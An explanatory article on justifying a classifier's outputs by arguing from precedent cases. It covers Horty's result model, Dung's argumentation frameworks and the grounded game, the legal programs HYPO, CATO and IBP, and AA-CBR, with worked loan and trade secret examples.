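# Justifying a classifier's decision by arguing from precedent cases

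## Classifiers, precedents and formal disputes

Case-based argumentation supports a decision by comparing it with earlier ones. Lawyers in common law countries do this daily. One side cites a precedent, a past case decided in its favor, and the other side points out a relevant difference between the precedent and the current case, or cites a past case decided the opposite way. Since the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence and law have written programs that produce such exchanges. Since about 2016, some researchers have also used them to justify the outputs of machine-learned programs whose workings are hard to follow. The program's training examples serve as the precedents. A proponent argues for the program's output, an opponent argues against it, and formal rules determine who wins.

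### Justifying an output from outside the model

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a few labels. A binary classifier has two, such as "grant" and "refuse" for a loan application. A learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, usually sets a classifier's rules. It uses training data, a table in which each row gives one past case's features (income, debts and so on) and the label it received. The algorithm adjusts the classifier until its outputs match most of those labels, and the classifier can then label cases outside the table.

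A classifier is a black box when the people who use it cannot inspect or understand its inner workings, either because a company keeps the model secret or because inspecting it reveals little. In *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) describe how the Dutch tax authorities used a black box to draw up risk profiles for childcare benefit fraud. The model was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality, and the authorities told the families it flagged to pay the money back. People can hardly contest a decision without knowing the grounds for it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation therefore requires organisations that automate such decisions to give "meaningful information about the logic involved".

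One response is to trace the model's computations or to build a simpler model in the first place. The alternative is to leave the model closed and explain its outputs afterwards, which researchers call post hoc explanation. A post hoc method is model-agnostic if it needs no access to the model's internals, and local if it explains single outputs rather than the whole model. Prakken and Ratsma's paper *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* (2022), on which much of the later work builds, presents a method that is both. Its user must know the classifier's input features and which outcome each tends to favour, have the labelled training data, and be able to see the classifier's output for a given input.

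Better-known post hoc methods such as LIME give each feature a weight that estimates how much it contributed to the output. An argument from precedent compares the case with other decided cases, so it can help explain why the case got this outcome and not the other one, which is what people usually want to know.

Prakken and Ratsma's method shows only under which assumptions somebody could justify a classifier's output by arguing from the training cases, and the user can accept or reject those assumptions. They accept that it does not show how the classifier reached the output. Similarly, a loan officer who defends a computer's refusal by pointing to a similar applicant whom the bank also refused tells the customer nothing about the computation. Older legal programs took a new case and produced arguments about how to decide it, whereas this method starts with the outcome and checks whether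 the precedents support it. If they do not, the classifier may be wrong, since learned classifiers are rarely right every time, but the model of argument may also be at fault.

The comparison between training data and case law is natural but loose. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues motivate it in *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning* (2022) by saying that a court and a machine learning system must both adhere to earlier decisions as closely as possible. A court has a duty to do so, whereas a classifier is only trained by a procedure that rewards a good overall fit, and it can depart from any single training case if doing so improves the fit elsewhere.

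### Factors, dimensions and four loan applications

Comparing cases formally requires a fixed way of describing them. A factor is a yes-or-no fact that tends to favour one side. In a dispute over a stolen trade secret, one factor is that the defendant bribed one of the plaintiff's employees, which favours the plaintiff. Another is that anyone could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart, which favours the defendant. A dimension is a feature with several ordered values, where moving along the order increasingly favours one side. The number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff had revealed the secret is a dimension, and higher numbers are better for the defendant. The side favoured by a factor, or by higher values of a dimension, is called its tendency.

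Suppose a bank records four features of each loan applicant. Income and debt are dimensions; higher income favours granting the loan and higher debt favours refusing it. A past missed payment is a factor for refusal, and a guarantor (someone who promises to pay if the applicant cannot) is a factor for granting. The bank has already decided on Ali and Bea, and Cem and Dora are new applicants.

| Applicant | Income (€1,000 a year) | Debt (€1,000) | Missed payment | Guarantor | Bank's decision |
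|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali | 40 | 10 | yes | no | granted |
| Bea | 30 | 20 | yes | no | refused |
| Cem | 45 | 5 | no | yes | none yet |
| Dora | 50 | 15 | no | no | none yet |

A fact situation is a value for every feature, which is one row without the decision. A case is a fact situation with an outcome, and a case base is a set of decided cases, here Ali's and Bea's. The focus case is the new case whose outcome somebody wants to justify. If the classifier outputs "grant" for Dora, the focus case is Dora's row with that outcome.

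Van Woerkom and colleagues mention that tendencies can come from knowledge engineering (asking people who know the field), statistics computed from the data, or a mixture. Some features have no single tendency. Low and high blood pressure, for example, can both be signs of illness while a value in between is a sign of health, and Prakken and Ratsma concede that their format cannot represent such a feature. Their format also treats features as independent of each other, so it cannot express that a bank might count a guarantor in an applicant's favour only when the applicant's income is low. For this reason, they suspect that the approach suits non-linear classifiers less well, and many black boxes are non-linear. AA-CBR, a method of predicting and explaining from cases, does not use tendencies, as *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) points out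 in its comparison with the legal models.

### When a precedent forces an outcome

Tendencies let us define exactly when a past decision settles a new case. Most of this literature uses a rule from the philosopher John Horty, who calls it the result model of precedential constraint. The rule captures *a fortiori* ("all the more so") reasoning: a precedent forces the same outcome in a new case if the new case is at least as strong for that outcome in every respect.

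In symbols, let *s* be an outcome, and write *v* ⪯ₛ *w* when the value *w* favours *s* at least as much as the value *v* does. For income and the outcome "grant", 40 ⪯ 45. For "refuse" the order runs the other way, so 45 ⪯ 40. Given two fact situations *P* and *Q*, where *P*(*d*) is the value of *P* on dimension *d*,

*P* ⪯ₛ *Q* if and only if *P*(*d*) ⪯ₛ *Q*(*d*) for every dimension *d*.

A case base then forces outcome *s* for *Q* if and only if it contains a case with fact situation *P* and outcome *s* such that *P* ⪯ₛ *Q*. A factor can be treated as a dimension with two values, absent and present. If all features are factors, *P* ⪯ₛ *Q* means that *Q* has every factor for *s* that *P* has and no factor against *s* that *P* lacks.

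Cem earns more than Ali, owes less, has never missed a payment, and has a guarantor. On every feature, his application supports a grant at least as strongly as Ali's. The bank granted Ali's, so precedent requires it to grant Cem's too. This holds even though the two men do not share a single value in the table, because the rule depends on how strongly each application supports a grant. Other methods instead copy the label of the most similar past case.

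If the classifier still outputs "refuse" for Cem, its output conflicts with the precedent. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) treats consistency with precedential constraint as the central question about a classifier's output. A conflict needs an explanation. The classifier may be wrong, the bank may have been unusually generous to Ali, or some fact outside the four columns may have mattered.

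Dora's case is harder because neither outcome is forced. She earns more than Ali and has a clean record, but she owes €15,000 where he owed €10,000, so his precedent does not force a grant. Bea's precedent does not force a refusal, because Dora earns more than Bea, owes less and has missed no payment. The literature calls Dora's larger debt a relevant difference from Ali's case because it weakens the argument from the precedent to the focus case. Her higher income is not a relevant difference, since it only strengthens that argument. A precedent forces its outcome in the focus case exactly when there are no relevant differences between the two cases.

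The same thing happens in the running example of van Woerkom and colleagues, about the risk that a convict will reoffend. Youth and prior offences both count towards "high risk". One man, aged 45 with four prior offences, received that label. Another is 50 and has five. His record supports the label more strongly than the first man's, but his age supports it less, so the first man's case does not force the label for him. Anyone who cites it as a precedent must claim that the extra offence makes up for the five extra years. For Dora, the corresponding claim is that €10,000 more income, perhaps together with a clean record, makes up for €5,000 more debt. The result model shows that the justification depends on this claim, but not whether the claim is true.

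A case base can also contradict itself. Suppose the bank's files contain a fifth applicant, Eli, who earned €45,000, owed €8,000, had missed a payment and had a guarantor. The bank refused him, although his application was at least as strong for a grant on every feature as Ali's, which it granted. A case base is consistent if it contains no such pair, meaning that no case was denied an outcome despite being at least as strong for it as another case that received it. Eli's case therefore makes the bank's case base inconsistent, which can create conflicting requirements for new applicants. Fay earns €42,000, owes €9,000, has missed a payment and has no guarantor. Her application is at least as strong for a grant as Ali's, so his case forces a grant. It is also at least as strong for a refusal as Eli's, because she earns less than he did, owes more and has no guarantor, so his case forces a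 refusal. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives a trade secret example with the same structure. One case was decided for the plaintiff, and a second, with more in the plaintiff's favour and less against, was decided for the defendant. Together they require a third case to be decided for both the plaintiff and the defendant.

Horty has a second model, the reason model, which also takes into account the reason the earlier court relied on. A row of training data has a label but no reason, so the result model fits classifiers more easily. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law are still extending the result model. One line of work adds intermediate factors between the raw facts and the outcome (in the bank's case, perhaps "reliable payer"). The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon objected that these layered models give wrong outcomes in some cases,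 mainly because they ignore that some facts may establish an intermediate factor more strongly than others. *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint* (2025) argues in reply that the layered version of the result model avoids this criticism when applied to the contested examples.

### Arguments that attack and defend

If a precedent forces the outcome, citing it is enough. In a case like Dora's, where no precedent does, the outcome is open to argument, so we need a precise definition of what it takes to win. Nearly everyone in this field takes that definition from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995).

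An abstract argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a relation that records which argument attacks which. "Abstract" means that the theory ignores what the arguments are made of. An argument is a dot, an attack is an arrow from one dot to another, and everything else follows from the pattern of arrows. Dung starts from a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war, about who is blocking negotiations:

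- *i₁*: my government cannot negotiate with yours, because yours does not recognise mine;
- *a*: your government does not recognise mine either;
- *i₂*: but your government is a terrorist government.

Here *i₁* and *a* attack each other because each is a claim that the other side is to blame. *i₂* attacks *a* because it is an excuse for the failure of recognition alleged in *a*, and nothing attacks *i₂*.

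A set of arguments defends an argument *x* if every attacker of *x* is attacked by some member of the set. A set is conflict-free if no member attacks another member, and admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. A framework can have many admissible sets, which may disagree with one another. The grounded extension is a cautious choice, and each framework has exactly one. Its construction starts with the empty set and collects all the arguments that the empty set defends, which are those that nothing attacks. The next round collects all the arguments that this new set defends, and the process continues until a round adds nothing. If *F*(*S*) is the set of arguments that *S* defends, the grounded extension is the smallest set *S* for which *F*(*S*) = *S*.

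In the quarrel, *F*(∅) = {*i₂*}. Since *i₂* defends *i₁* against *a*, *F*({*i₂*}) = {*i₁*, *i₂*}, and applying *F* again adds nothing. Without *i₂*, the two remaining arguments would attack each other and the grounded extension would be empty. Dung also gives a well-known example of this pattern, in which Nixon was a Quaker and therefore a pacifist, but also a Republican and therefore not one, so a sceptical reasoner concludes nothing.

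Another way to compute the grounded extension is to label the arguments, as Modgil and Caminada do in *Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2009). The procedure first labels IN every argument that nothing attacks, then labels OUT every argument that an IN argument attacks. Next it labels IN every argument whose attackers are all OUT, and it repeats the last two steps until it can add no more labels. Arguments left without a label are undecided. If *a* attacks *b*, *b* attacks *c*, and *d* and *e* attack each other, the first round makes *a* IN and *b* OUT, the second makes *c* IN, and *d* and *e* stay undecided. The grounded extension is the set of IN arguments, {*a*, *c*}.

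### The grounded game

The procedure above computes the status of every argument at once. Someone who wants to justify a single decision cares about only one argument, and can use a game that looks much more like a dispute, played between a proponent, PRO, and an opponent, OPP.

PRO opens with the argument under test, and the players take turns. OPP may play any argument that attacks PRO's last one, even one it has used before. PRO must play an argument that attacks OPP's last one and may not repeat an earlier move in the same dispute. In the version relevant here, PRO also may not play an argument that OPP's last one attacks. A player who cannot move loses that dispute.

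A single win by PRO proves little, since OPP may have played badly. PRO needs a winning strategy, which is a plan of replies that wins however OPP plays. The strategy is a tree. After each move by PRO, it branches into all the attacks open to OPP, and after each attack it contains one reply by PRO. Every branch ends with a move by PRO. PRO must answer every possible attack but needs only one good reply to each, as in the definition of defence.

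In the quarrel, PRO opens with *i₁*, and OPP's only attack is *a*. Both *i₁* and *i₂* attack *a*, but PRO cannot use *i₁*, because *a* attacks it. PRO plays *i₂*, OPP has no reply, and so PRO has a winning strategy for *i₁*. Without *i₂*, PRO cannot answer *a* and loses, which agrees with the grounded extension being empty in that case.

Modgil and Caminada explain that barring PRO from replying with an argument that its target attacks back only removes wasted moves. Suppose PRO answers *x* with *y*, and *x* also attacks *y*. OPP can then play *x* again, against *y*. Since PRO may not repeat *y*, PRO needs another argument against *x*, just as it did one round earlier. In a legal dispute, two precedents that merely contradict each other do not advance the proponent's case, so the proponent has to bring something that the opposing precedent does not itself counter.

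A winning strategy proves that the opening argument belongs to the grounded extension. The proof works from the leaves of the tree upwards. Each branch ends with an argument by PRO to which OPP has no reply. Since OPP could have played any attacker, this argument has no attackers and is IN from the first round. The OPP argument it attacks is therefore OUT. The PRO argument one step higher is also IN, because the tree contains all its attackers and they are all OUT. The same reasoning continues up to the opening argument.

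Conversely, PRO can always win if the opening argument is in the grounded extension. Every member of the extension joined in some round, and whenever *x* attacks a member, some member that joined earlier attacks *x*. PRO answers each attacker *x* with the earliest-joining member that attacks *x*. This reply is legal because *x* cannot attack it back. If *x* did, a still earlier member would have to attack *x*, and there is none. Each argument PRO plays joined in an earlier round than PRO's last one, so PRO never repeats an argument and OPP eventually runs out of moves. Modgil and Caminada state the equivalence as a theorem for all finite frameworks.

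The falling numbers also mean that no argument in the grounded extension relies on itself, even indirectly, for its defence. *Strong admissibility revisited* studies this property, called strong admissibility, and uses it to measure how long such games take. In the standard grounded game, the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of arguments that the proof has to label, while in a rival game it grows only linearly. In the disputes about precedents that van Woerkom and colleagues describe, each branch of a winning strategy is at most three moves long, so exponential growth is not much of a concern.

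Now let the classifier output "grant" for Dora, with only Ali and Bea on file, and let PRO defend that output with Ali's case:

- *a*: the bank granted Ali's application, so it should grant Dora's;
- *b*: Dora owes €5,000 more than Ali did;
- *c*: Dora earns €10,000 more than Ali did, which makes up for the debt.

The argument *b* attacks *a*, and *c* attacks *b*. PRO plays *a*, OPP plays *b*, PRO plays *c*, and OPP is out of moves. The grounded extension is {*a*, *c*}. PRO's win depends on *c*, but the game does not test whether the extra income makes up for the debt. *c* stands because whoever drew the graph included it and drew no attack on it. An analyst could reverse the result by adding an argument attacking *c*, that income from a temporary job makes up for nothing.

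OPP also has a precedent to cite:

- *d*: the bank refused Bea's application, so it should refuse Dora's.

The arguments *a* and *d* attack each other. OPP can now answer *a* with either *b* or *d*, and PRO's strategy must cover both. PRO can still answer *b* with *c*. But if OPP plays *d*, PRO has no legal reply and loses, because the only argument that attacks *d* is *a*, which PRO has already played and which *d* attacks in return. The grounded extension shrinks to {*c*}, which keeps the point about Dora's income but no longer supports the grant. To win again, PRO needs an argument that attacks *d* and that *d* does not attack, for instance that Dora earns €20,000 more than Bea did, owes €5,000 less and has never missed a payment. If that argument is added to the graph and nothing attacks it, PRO can answer both of OPP's replies, and *a* returns to the grounded extension.

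## How HYPO and CATO argued trade secret cases

In Dora's case, somebody had to think of the arguments before the grounded game could test them. The programs HYPO and CATO produced such arguments automatically from files of decided cases, and later methods for justifying a classifier's output use many of the same kinds of argument. Edwina Rissland and her doctoral student Kevin Ashley built HYPO at the University of Massachusetts in the 1980s. Ashley and his student Vincent Aleven built CATO at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1990s.

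Both programs address whether a defendant misappropriated a plaintiff's trade secret under American law. The plaintiff is often a company whose product a competitor has imitated. The plaintiff must show that the information was valuable and that it made reasonable efforts to keep the information secret. It must also show that the defendant either used information the defendant knew to be confidential or obtained the information by dubious means such as bribery. Defendants typically answer that the information was available from legitimate sources or that they developed it independently.

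### HYPO's three-step argument

HYPO describes cases with thirteen dimensions. One is the number of outsiders who were told the secret, and another ranks the plaintiff's security measures on an eight-step scale. Bench-Capon shows in *HYPO's Legacy* that most of the others have only two values or even one. For example, a bribe to an employee helps the plaintiff, but the absence of a bribe does not help the defendant.

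The case base held 33 cases, few of which used more than four or five dimensions. Bench-Capon says a statistical model would not have suited the project because it would have needed hundreds or thousands of cases, each analysed by hand, and because lawyers do not argue by fitting curves to data.

*Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) describes a run of HYPO on a real dispute. Crown Industries had developed a hydraulic power pack for automatic doors and complained that a competitor, Kawneer, had copied it. Crown had already sold the packs to five shops and disclosed details to a third party and to Kawneer. HYPO first determines which dimensions apply to the new case and which are near misses, meaning that they would apply if one or more further facts were true. It then retrieves the precedents that share any of these dimensions and ranks them by how "on point" they are. One precedent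 is more on point than another if it shares with the new case all the dimensions that the other shares, plus at least one more. A precedent that shares three dimensions therefore does not outrank one that shares two, unless those two are among the three.

From this ranking HYPO builds an argument in three steps:

1. Kawneer, the defendant, cites *Midland-Ross* and *Yokana*, in which the plaintiffs had disclosed their secrets to outsiders and lost.
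2. Crown distinguishes *Midland-Ross*, where the plaintiff had told 100 outsiders and not just a handful. It also cites a counterexample, *Data General*, in which the plaintiff won despite disclosures to 6,000 outsiders.
3. Kawneer distinguishes *Data General*, because the outsiders in that case had agreed to keep the secret and Crown's had not.

The court that decided the real dispute also relied on *Midland-Ross*. HYPO sets out what each side can argue but gives no verdict, because Ashley and Rissland regard this kind of reasoning as adversarial and think there is seldom one right answer.

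HYPO, named for its hypotheticals, can also change the facts of a case to show how the argument would change. If Crown's customers had promised confidentiality, *Data General* would share both that promise and the disclosures with Crown's case, making it more on point than either of Kawneer's precedents. Crown could cite it in the second step and point out that nobody had promised confidentiality in *Midland-Ross* or *Yokana*. A lawyer learns from this which missing fact would have helped Crown.

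### CATO's factors and a stolen cocktail

CATO was a tutoring program for first-year law students. It replaced HYPO's dimensions with 26 factors, thirteen for each side, and its case base grew to 148 cases. A person reads each case and decides which factors are present, and the program works only with the resulting list. The absence of a factor generally favours neither side. Security measures are the exception, because one factor favours plaintiffs who took them and another favours the defendant if the plaintiff took none. Neither factor applies if the plaintiff took some precautions but too few to count in its favour.

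Factors make cases easy to compare, but they discard quantities. CATO would record "secrets disclosed to outsiders" whether there were 100 outsiders or a handful, so Crown could no longer distinguish *Midland-Ross* by the number. Bench-Capon adds in *Some Observations on Modelling Case Based Reasoning With Formal Argument Models* that somebody has to choose the point at which a quantity becomes a factor. If the law asks whether a person was abroad for a long time, the whole case may depend on what counts as long, and an analyst who enters "long absence" as a factor has already decided it.

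*Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* became a standard example in this literature. Prakken, Wyner and colleagues (2013) retell it in *A formalisation of argumentation schemes for case-based reasoning in ASPIC+*. Tony Mason, a bartender, invented a popular cocktail called Lynchburg Lemonade and talked about it with a sales representative of the distillery. About a year later the distillery was preparing a national campaign for the drink, and Mason received nothing. A jury found for him but awarded only one dollar. The table lists CATO's factors for Mason's case and for three precedents. The examples below treat his case as undecided.

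| Factor | Favours | *Mason* | *Yokana* | *American Precision* | *Bryce* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1: plaintiff disclosed the secret in negotiations | defendant | yes | | | yes |
| F4: defendant agreed not to disclose it | plaintiff | | | | yes |
| F6: plaintiff took security measures | plaintiff | yes | | | yes |
| F7: employee brought tools to the defendant | plaintiff | | yes | yes | |
| F10: plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders | defendant | | yes | | |
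| F15: product was unique | plaintiff | yes | | | |
| F16: others could reverse-engineer the product | defendant | yes | yes | yes | |
| F18: products were identical | plaintiff | | | | yes |
| F21: defendant knew the information was confidential | plaintiff | yes | | yes | yes |
| Winner | | open | defendant | plaintiff | plaintiff |

Heng Zheng works through the first three cases in a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*, edited by Castagna, Mosca and colleagues (2021). The distillery first cites *Yokana*. In that case, as in the distillery's, others could work out the secret by examining the product, and the defendant won.

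Mason answers with the differences that help him. He took security measures, his product was unique and the distillery knew that the recipe was confidential, none of which was true in *Yokana*. The plaintiff in *Yokana* had also disclosed its secret to outsiders. Mason does not mention the tools. Their absence from his case helps only the distillery, so it is not a relevant difference, and CATO was supposed to teach students to leave such differences out. Mason then cites *American Precision*, which the plaintiff won, as a counterexample. It is more on point than *Yokana* because it shares with his case both the possibility of reverse engineering and the defendant's knowledge that the information was confidential.

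In the third step, the distillery distinguishes *American Precision*. Unlike the plaintiff in that case, Mason disclosed his recipe in negotiations, and no employee brought tools to the distillery. Neither precedent forces an outcome for Mason under Horty's rule.

CATO has eight such moves. One is to cite a favourable case to show that a weakness is not fatal. The Alabama court that heard Mason's case did this in a passage of its judgment that Bench-Capon (2021) quotes in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*. It noted that courts had protected trade secrets even when competent people could easily duplicate them, and it cited two earlier cases in support.

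Aleven and Ashley (1995), in *Using a Well-Structured Model to Teach in an Ill-Structured Domain*, tried an early version of CATO on 17 law students. Seven used it in pairs while Ashley guided them, and ten learned the same material in a classroom. The CATO group did no better than the classroom group. On the argument questions in the final test, the two groups averaged 41% and 46% of the available marks, while the program's own answers earned 78%. In a later blind test, according to AcaWiki's summary of *Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills*, CATO was among the best in the class at basic arguments but below average at writing a legal memo, which has to combine such arguments into a whole.

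### Playing a difference down or up

The version that the 17 students used had no information about why a factor matters. Aleven later added some in a factor hierarchy. The 26 factors are at the bottom, and each is a reason for or against one or more abstract factors above it, such as "the plaintiff made efforts to maintain secrecy". Five legal issues are at the top. Factors under the same abstract factor can conflict. If the defendant agreed to keep the secret but the plaintiff later waived confidentiality, the waiver cancels the agreement. If the defendant used deception but also reverse-engineered the product, it is much less clear whether the defendant acquired the information by questionable means, which may depend on details that the factors leave out.

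The hierarchy helps both sides argue about how much a difference matters. Suppose Mason cites *Bryce*, which a software company won. The company had presented its design method to the defendants in the hope of a sale, and they then produced a manual that duplicated its procedures and forms. The distillery points out that the defendants in *Bryce* had agreed not to disclose the information, while the distillery had made no such promise. Mason can downplay this difference by substitution, arguing that his security measures show an effort to maintain secrecy just as an agreement does.

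The distillery may also object that others could reverse-engineer the cocktail, a factor missing from *Bryce*. Mason can downplay this difference by cancellation. The possibility of reverse engineering supports the claim that the information was already available, but the uniqueness of his product counts against it.

A third difference is harder for Mason to answer. The products in *Bryce* were identical, which suggests that the defendants used the plaintiff's information. None of the factors on Mason's list bears on whether the distillery used his information, so he has nothing to substitute. The distillery can emphasise the difference by arguing that the plaintiff in *Bryce* had evidence on a whole issue where Mason has none.

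The strength of a downplaying argument depends on how close the factors are in the hierarchy. Bench-Capon considers a substitution more persuasive when the two factors have a close common ancestor. Bribery is a good substitute for deception, for instance, because both are improper means of getting information. But Aleven built the hierarchy by hand, and Prakken and colleagues acknowledge that someone else could have built a different one, so the parties might dispute the links between factors. Researchers still disagree about how such hierarchies should constrain a decision.

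The hierarchy does not establish that a substitute is good enough, either. In *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values*, Bench-Capon and Sartor object that programs like HYPO identify differences between cases without justifying why those differences should or should not count as significant. CATO also offers arguments about significance, but it leaves the user to decide whether they are convincing. Bench-Capon and Sartor think a real justification must appeal to the values the law protects, such as productive economic activity or the enjoyment of property, and to which of these the community puts first.

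### Turning the moves into formal arguments

HYPO and CATO were working programs whose moves had no general logical definition. In 1998 Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor provided one by translating each precedent into two rules and a priority between them. One rule contains all the plaintiff's factors and the other all the defendant's, and the winner's rule takes priority. *American Precision* becomes:

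- *r₁*: F7 and F21 → the plaintiff wins;
- *r₂*: F16 → the defendant wins;
- *r₁* has priority over *r₂*.

The players in their dialogue game use such rules to attack and defend a claim. Mason's case has no F7, so he has to broaden *r₁* by dropping F7, which leaves "F21 → the plaintiff wins", and claim that the priority still holds. The distillery can reply that the tools may have made the difference in *American Precision*. It can also reply that its own rule is now stronger, because it has F1 as well as F16, and that no court has ranked that combination below F21.

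This shows what Mason has to assume. Bench-Capon observes that a broadened rule has no justification until a judge endorses it in an actual case, so the user has to say whether the distinction blocks the argument. More precedents would not help much, because CATO's thirteen factors for each side allow over 8,000 combinations per side and more than 67 million comparisons between them, far more than the courts could ever settle. The method also normally assumes that an extra factor for one side strengthens that side's case. Prakken and Sartor allow for exceptions, since two factors that each favour one side on their own may together favour the other.

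In 2011, Wyner, Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Towards Formalising Argumentation about Legal Cases*, rewrote CATO's moves as argument schemes, which are patterns of inference with standard ways of attacking them. The main argument for a plaintiff uses two schemes:

1. The precedent and the new case share the plaintiff's factors *P* and the defendant's factors *D*, and the plaintiff won the precedent. Therefore *P* outweighs *D*.
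2. The two cases share *P* and *D*, and *P* outweighs *D*. Therefore the plaintiff should win the new case.

An undercutter attacks the step from premises to conclusion without disputing the premises. A plaintiff's factor that only the precedent has undercuts the inference to the preference, because that factor may have decided the precedent. A defendant's factor that only the new case has undercuts the inference to the outcome, because the court in the precedent did not consider it. Substitution and cancellation undercut these undercutters. A counterexample instead supports the opposite preference.

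When Mason cites *Bryce*, *P* is {F6, F21} and *D* is {F1}. The security measures and the distillery's knowledge outweighed the disclosure in negotiations in *Bryce*, so they should do so again. The distillery has three undercutters:

| The distillery's attack | Mason's reply |
|---|---|
| Others could reverse-engineer his product (F16). | The product was unique (F15), which cancels F16. |
| The defendants in *Bryce* had agreed not to disclose (F4). | He took security measures (F6), which substitute for F4. |
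| The products in *Bryce* were identical (F18). | None. |

Nothing attacks the argument from F18, so the labelling procedure described earlier marks it IN and marks the preference it attacks OUT. Mason's argument depends on this preference, so it fails too, even though he has answered the other two attacks. He may still win with a different precedent, and he did win in court. The failure also depends on how somebody coded his case, because CATO's list for *Mason* does not include identical products, although the distillery was promoting a drink with the same name as his.

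The 2013 version by Prakken and colleagues puts the schemes into ASPIC+, a general framework that gives arguments the internal structure Dung's framework leaves out. They prove that the accepted conclusions cannot contradict each other and include everything that follows strictly from them. The proof does not show that the factors, the hierarchy or the substitutions are right, because the framework takes them as input.

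### From arguing to predicting

HYPO and CATO had no classifier's output to justify and were not designed to predict who would win. Good arguments may still help predict outcomes. Aleven (2003), in *Using background knowledge in case-based legal reasoning*, found that CATO's arguments about the significance of distinctions did so in trade secret cases.

Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley built a program for this purpose, Issue-Based Prediction (IBP), and published it in 2003. It joins CATO's five issues into one logical structure. The plaintiff wins if the information was a trade secret and the defendant misappropriated it. A trade secret must be valuable, and the plaintiff must have tried to keep it secret. Misappropriation requires either improper means or use of the information in breach of a confidential relationship. IBP sorts the factors by issue, determines which side each issue favours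 and combines the results. If the factors on an issue conflict, it searches for precedents to resolve the conflict.

Unlike CATO, IBP also accounts for the strength of factors. A factor is weak if it raises the favoured side's chance of winning by less than 20% over the baseline, and IBP ignores any issue with only weak factors. "Knock-out" factors raise that chance by at least 80%.

A test of IBP used CATO's 148 cases and a few dozen more. Bench-Capon reports that IBP predicted 170 outcomes correctly, got 15 wrong and abstained once, an accuracy of about 91%. The best standard learning program reached 88%. A version of HYPO reached only 68%, mainly because it abstained in 50 cases. When it did answer, it was right 93% of the time. HYPO's arguments thus predicted the outcome well when they clearly favoured one side, but often they didn't clearly favour either.

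For all these results, people read the cases and chose the factors. Santosh, Ashley and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* that every earlier program of this type also relied on people for this. Brüninghaus and Ashley tried to automate the step with SMILE, which looks for CATO's factors in written case summaries. When SMILE supplied the factors, IBP's accuracy fell to about 70%.

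## AA-CBR: predicting by disputes between cases whose features take no side

Unlike HYPO, CATO and IBP, AA-CBR (abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning) does not need anyone to decide in advance which side each factor favours. *Explanation for Case-Based Reasoning via Abstract Argumentation* (Čyras, Satoh and Toni, 2016) presents it as a method for case-based reasoning in general, not just in law. In AA-CBR, a case is a set of features with one of two outcomes.

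AA-CBR also makes its own predictions. It sets up a dispute among past cases about a new one, and the result determines the prediction. Unlike a justification built around a black box, the dispute therefore shows how the method reached its output.

### From a case base to a prediction

Suppose a bank decides on credit card applications and records only which features each applicant has. Gita's and Hugo's applications are modeled on an example in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*.

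| Applicant | Features | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gita | limited credit history | refused |
| Hugo | limited credit history, low income, stable job | approved |
| Ines | limited credit history, late payments | refused |
| Jan | limited credit history, low income, stable job, good relationship with the bank | none yet |
| Kim | limited credit history, stable job | none yet |

The method has five steps:

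1. The user picks a default outcome, the one to expect when nothing is known about an applicant. It enters the dispute as a case with no features. Let the default here be "approve".
2. A past case can attack another case if the two have opposite outcomes and the attacker has all the other's features and at least one more. The attacker is an exception to the simpler case. Hugo's case attacks Gita's, and Gita's attacks the default.
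3. Only the closest such case attacks. Ines's case also has more features than the default and the opposite outcome, but Gita's refusal lies between the two. Ines's case therefore does not attack the default.
4. The new case attacks every past case that has a feature the new case lacks, which removes that past case from the dispute. Jan has no late payments, so his application attacks Ines's case.
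5. If the grounded extension contains the default case, the prediction is the default outcome. Otherwise it is the opposite one.

A case (*X*, *o*) attacks a case (*Y*, *p*) if and only if *o* ≠ *p*, *Y* ⊊ *X*, and the case base contains no (*Z*, *o*) with *Y* ⊊ *Z* ⊊ *X*. A new case *N* attacks (*Y*, *p*) if and only if *Y* ⊈ *N*.

For Jan, nothing attacks Hugo's case, so it is IN. Hugo's case attacks Gita's, which is therefore OUT. The default has no other attacker, so it is IN, and AA-CBR predicts that the bank will approve Jan's application. Kim's income is not low, so her application attacks Hugo's case as well as Ines's. With no attacker left, Gita's case is IN and the default is OUT, so AA-CBR predicts a refusal.

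A past case can attack only past cases with fewer features, so these attacks cannot form a cycle. Every argument ends up IN or OUT, unless the case base contains two cases with identical features and opposite outcomes.

### The dispute tree as an explanation

A dispute tree presents this reasoning as an exchange between PRO, who defends the default, and OPP. PRO opens with the default case. The tree branches like a winning strategy in the grounded game, except that PRO may have no reply to some of OPP's moves.

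Jan's tree has a single branch. PRO says that the bank should approve any application it knows nothing against. OPP cites Gita, who had a limited credit history and got no card. PRO cites Hugo, who got a card. Like Jan, Hugo had a limited credit history but also a low income and a stable job. OPP has no answer. Čyras and colleagues call a tree admissible if PRO answers every move by OPP and no argument appears on both sides. Any admissible tree for the default case counts as an explanation of the default outcome.

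Kim's tree starts with the same three moves, but OPP then plays Kim's application, because Hugo's low income makes his case irrelevant to hers. Nothing can attack the new case, so PRO loses. This tree is maximal, meaning that PRO has answered every OPP move that can be answered. When the default loses, the explanation is a maximal tree, which shows PRO's failed defence.

A tree can have several branches, and PRO must win on every one. *Constructing and Explaining Case Models*, by Fungwacharakorn, Satoh and Verheij, gives the example of a delivery company that pays no penalty by default. Past cases required a penalty for late goods and for damaged goods, but not for damaged interchangeable goods that the company replaced. In the new case, the company damaged interchangeable goods and replaced them, but they also arrived late. The company can answer the objection about damage but not the one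 about lateness, so it has to pay.

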